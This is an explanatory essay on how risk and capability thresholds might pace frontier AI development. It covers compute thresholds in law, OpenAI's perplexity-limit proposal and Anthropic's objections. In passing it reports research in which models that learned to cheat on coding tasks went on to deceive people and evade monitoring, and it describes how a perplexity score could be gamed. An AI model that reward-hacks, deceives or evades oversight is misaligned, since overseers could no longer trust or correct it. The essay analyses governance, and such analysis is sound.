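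Aviation has one of the strictest limits. American and European regulators accept a system failure that would destroy an airliner only if its probability is no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. A tenth of these were due to the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million flight hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them. The 100 was a convenient guess, so the limit is partly a convention.

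The American nuclear regulator's goal is at most one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one every 25 years on average. Britain's safety regulator normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, companies must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

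Engineers can't watch an aircraft for a billion hours, so they calculate how often it will fail from the failure rates of its parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails once in 10,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works because engineers can test pumps and check that the two don't share a power supply. Nobody has such failure rates for an AI system's safeguards, and an attacker who gets past one filter may know how to get past the next.

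*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise between risk limits and capability thresholds. A company would first state a risk limit, for example that its model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. It would use that limit to set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions, because it can test more reliably whether a model has reached them. The paper also argues that risk limits should play a more direct role if estimates improve, and that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them.

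This arrangement gives a company a reason to set a capability threshold at one level rather than another. It still requires a quantitative risk model, because someone has to estimate how much harm an AI model at the threshold would cause. A company that dislikes the result could adjust the estimate instead of the threshold, so outsiders need to see both.

Few outsiders can tell what level of risk would change an AI company's decision. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Some also judged their own risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry.

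The assessment gives two good reasons for stating a limit. A company without one still accepts some level of risk whenever it chooses its safeguards, but nobody else can tell what that level is. A written limit also makes it obvious when the company relaxes it. The scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behaved, and some companies have since rewritten their policies. Unwillingness may not be the only cause of the low scores. Even a company that matched the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. This fits Koessler and colleagues' view that the estimates are the hard part.

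### Choosing without an agreed probability

When people can't agree on the probabilities or on how to model the problem, analysts call this deep uncertainty. One response is to look for a policy that does acceptably well across the disputed range, even if it isn't the best anywhere in it.

Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a government has three options. It can do nothing, require safeguards that cost $5 billion and halve the risk, or ban the technology, which would cost $150 billion in lost benefits and remove 90% of the risk. The table shows each policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in billions of dollars.

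| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Safeguards | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.5 | 150.1 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 155 |
| 50% | 500 | 255 | 200 |

Doing nothing could turn out $300 billion worse than the best option, a ban about $149 billion worse, and safeguards at most $55 billion worse. A government that wants to limit its worst mistake should therefore choose safeguards. Most people in the dispute would probably agree with that choice, because safeguards are the best of the three options for anyone who puts the risk between 1% and about 36%.

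If the risk is really 0.1%, the government has wasted $4.5 billion by choosing safeguards. If it is 50%, choosing safeguards over a ban costs an extra $55 billion in expected losses. Someone confident in either estimate will see the compromise as a mistake, and may be right.

The method doesn't avoid arguments about probability either. If the government also takes an expert's 90% estimate seriously, safeguards could be $215 billion worse than a ban, and the ban becomes the choice with the smallest worst-case mistake. A single extreme estimate can therefore decide the outcome, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Averaging the estimates would reduce each expert's influence, but someone would have to decide how much weight each estimate gets.

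A government can make a mistake less harmful by choosing a policy that it can change later. It might require safeguards now, prepare the inspections that a ban would need, and announce which test results would trigger the ban. If the risk turns out to be low, it will have only required safeguards and made some preparations. But this works only if the evidence arrives in time to act on it, and the two sides disagree about whether it will.

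## Thresholds as a means of coordination

A company may be willing to take a precaution only if its rivals do the same. In the race model, a team that was the only one to take precautions earned nothing. Rivals in that position have to agree on when each will hold back, and a crude threshold can help them do so even if nothing special happens at that point.

### Focal points and visible breaches

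In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would have worked just as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

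Schelling also used the idea to explain why armies in the Second World War avoided poison gas on the battlefield. Enemies could keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Similarly, a round limit of 10²⁵ operations is easier to settle on than one of 1.7 × 10²⁵, although the second may be at least as good a guide to danger.

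A threshold works as a focal point only if it is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Two labs might each privately think that nobody should train a more capable model this year, yet still go ahead because neither can tell what the other thinks. A joint public statement could stop both, even if neither learned anything new about AI from it.

The people in Schelling's example wanted to meet, but a lab may gain by crossing an agreed line. It has less reason to do so if others will notice quickly. Suppose two labs each earn $3 billion a month while both respect a limit and $1 billion once neither does, and a lab that breaks it alone earns $5 billion a month until the other finds out. If that takes one month, the lab that broke the limit gains $2 billion and then loses $2 billion in every later month. If it takes a year, that lab first gains $24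 billion, and the race may end before its later losses cancel the gain.

### What makes a good line

A good threshold is easy for outsiders to observe and hard for companies to game. It should also be related to danger, or companies will have little reason to respect it. These properties conflict. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can infer little from the count about what a model can do. A threshold defined as "AI that could escape human control" describes the danger directly, but there is no direct way to measure whether a model has crossed it.

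In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count towards a limit on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that experts would apply in the same way and that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but they exempt some work so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety research. Because each exemption is a possible loophole, they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI development, and would drop certain exemptions if they proved too hard to judge.

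### When nobody knows where the danger starts

An agreed line differs from a natural threshold, which causes damage when it is crossed. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much it matters whether people know where a natural threshold is.

Their participants played in groups of ten. Each player had €20 in a fund they couldn't spend, plus €11 to keep or spend on chips. They could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each player €15. Before buying chips, players could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

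Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. The payoffs show why this matters:

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Best total for the group | 150 chips | 200 chips |
| Each player's final money, if all contribute equally | €32.50 | €30 |
| Effect on one player of withholding a single €1 chip | Loses €14.05 | Gains €0.80 |

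With a known threshold, a missing chip triggers the catastrophe, so a player who trusts the others to contribute should contribute too. With an unknown threshold, a missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Withholding a chip then costs the player 15 cents on average, plus the 5 cents the chip would have paid.

People behaved much as these incentives suggest. Groups that knew the threshold nearly always avoided catastrophe. In groups that didn't, cooperation collapsed, although players still agreed on ambitious targets. Some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made little difference.

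In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. With the payoffs above, a €1 chip is worth its price to the buyer if

0.05 + 15 / width > 1

which means a range narrower than about 16 chips. Halving the original range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave each player better off withholding.

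This is discouraging for AI. Nobody knows at what level of ability AI would become uncontrollable, or whether there is a single such level. Better research might narrow the range considerably without changing what any lab does. Agreeing that a catastrophe lies somewhere ahead isn't enough either, because the players in the uncertain groups also agreed on that.

The experiments also suggest a remedy, which is for governments or customers to reliably punish any lab that passes a stated point. Labs would then face a known threshold regardless of where the real danger lay. The penalty would have to exceed what a lab gains by crossing, and experiments with people playing for about €30 are an imperfect guide to the size of that gain. The players also bought their chips without seeing what the others bought, whereas labs can watch one another and respond, which may make cooperation easier.

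### Alert scales in other fields

In March 2002 the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, from green to red. Over the next nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. The government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain only. People couldn't tell from an orange alert where an attack might happen or what to do.

Officials were probably reluctant to lower the level because they would be blamed if an attack followed. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat, recommend precautions and expire on a set date unless renewed. Officials therefore have to justify keeping an alert rather than ending it. AI companies have the opposite incentive, to keep the level low, because declaring a higher one costs them money.

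Astronomers had more success with the Torino scale, adopted in 1999, which rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 by its chance of hitting Earth and its impact energy. The original wording alarmed people about objects that astronomers expected to rule out as threats, so astronomers revised it in 2005. Level 1 changed from "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". Levels 2 to 4, formerly "meriting concern", now merit "attention by astronomers", and their descriptions say that new observations will very likely lower the rating to 0.

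That happened to the asteroid Apophis, which reached level 4 in December 2004 with a 2.7% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. Astronomers ruled out the collision within days. A rating often rises before it falls because new observations shrink the region through which the asteroid might pass. If Earth takes up 1% of that region and the region shrinks by half with Earth still inside, the chance rises to 2%. It drops to zero once a further observation shows that Earth is outside the region.

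Astronomers in different countries reach the same Torino scale rating because they share their observations and can check one another's calculations. An AI company, by contrast, assigns a tier to its own model, largely from evidence that rivals can't see.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a line that is easier to check, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers usually estimate this as six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

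6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That puts it above the European Union's line and below California's.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Status above the line | The law presumes "systemic risk", which the developer can contest | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |

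Neither law prohibits developers from training models above its threshold. Lawmakers based the thresholds on computing power because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies from the requirements. California's threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked.

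Compute thresholds weaken over time because better software lets developers reach a given capability with less computing power, as the research group Epoch AI explains. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations will take about a ninth as many two years later, and soon afterwards fewer than even the European threshold.

There are signs that California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations no longer covers all of the most advanced models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the state of the art. Some might still pass the threshold if one adds up all their training stages, as California requires. A developer that has trained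 even one model above the threshold must also still publish a framework. But it wouldn't have to publish a report on a new model below the threshold, however capable that model was.

Lawmakers anticipated some need to update thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it as subject to the same rules, and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. Frequent changes would keep thresholds more closely matched to the danger, but they would make it harder for a company to know years ahead which rules its next model will face.

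### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the resources used to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Suppose a model assigns four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 25% just before reading each one. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model did as well as if it had chosen evenly among four options each time. A model that gave every token 50% would do better, with a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

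OpenAI measured its models on its own computer code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the results. The last column assumes that OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to make mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 47% |
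| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A week later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could loosen these limits as safeguards improve.

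One clear advantage of perplexity over computing power is that it improves when training methods do. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power would avoid a compute limit but not a perplexity limit.

A log-perplexity threshold would also have caught an acceleration that a compute limit might miss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

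### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It ignores the reinforcement learning that then teaches the model to solve problems and carry out tasks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, report the figures behind this objection:

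| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index of overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI during that time, but it would do more now because pretraining has been improving quickly again.

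This objection defeats a perplexity limit used alone, but Pachocki didn't propose using it alone, and he lists progress outside pretraining among his idea's weaknesses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a partial limit would be better than none. But they think reinforcement learning on existing models could plausibly produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such an AI could find ways around the limit.

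Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its score worse without making the model any weaker. If the company moved 6% of the model's probability to nonsense tokens that never appear, the model's log-perplexity would rise by 0.06, for example from 0.70 to 0.76. The company could reverse the change whenever it wanted to use the model.

An auditor with access to the model would easily spot that trick. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones and point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900. The one that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 900 has a loss of 1.00. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the total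 loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all companies, so this objection mainly supports having an auditor.

The third objection is the most worrying. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Its November 2025 research, described by 极客慢生活, found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other settings. Companies already invest heavily in reinforcement learning, so how much more effort they would shift to it is a guess, but they seem likely to shift some. A second limit on the finished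 model's abilities would address this.

Larsen and colleagues also note that, under most limits, researchers would keep finding better training methods that companies couldn't yet use. If a limit of 0.76 held for a year and methods improved at the 2026 rate, a company could drop to about 0.60 as soon as the limit ended, passing straight through the range where OpenAI expects new abilities. They support the proposal despite this problem because a delay gives safety researchers time, and companies could relax the limit in small steps.

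Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes similar measures and reports the company's own figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

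These measures are closer to the danger but harder for a rival to verify. METR had unusually good access when it studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. A rival such as OpenAI might therefore never know if Anthropic broke a limit on research speed.

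OpenAI has so far proposed a scale but no specific limit on it, and labs can't converge on a limit until someone names one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### Shared words and shared restraint

Over three years, company tiers have clearly given developers a common vocabulary. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, now describes the practice in general terms. According to Williams and Freund, the frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

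Anthropic's example was one cause, and a promise to governments was another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. This was formally an agreement to hold back, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had reached them, so rivals had no common threshold and no clear way to detect a breach.

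There is some evidence of shared restraint among AI companies when safeguards are inexpensive. Anthropic reports that several competitors now use bioweapons filters like its own. These filters cost a company far less than a pause does, and they put it at little disadvantage against competitors that don't have them.

Anthropic gradually weakened its implied promise to pause. Under its first policy, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version added a broader exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. When Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, it argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

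Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards for future models and allow itself to lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the new policy, each would wait for another to strengthen its safeguards first. Anthropic has also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguard that it can adopt at a similar cost, which would help once one company had done so.

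OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's in November show that companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's pause came "at a real competitive cost". But each company stopped on its own terms, and neither pause required rivals to do anything, so the pauses do not yet amount to coordination.

The laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer in California has to publish a framework and follow it, which makes a broken promise easier to see, but the state doesn't decide how strict the framework must be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposed principles, which include evaluators based inside companies and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law could bind companies that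 would never sign a voluntary agreement, but legislators would still have to choose a measure and set a threshold.
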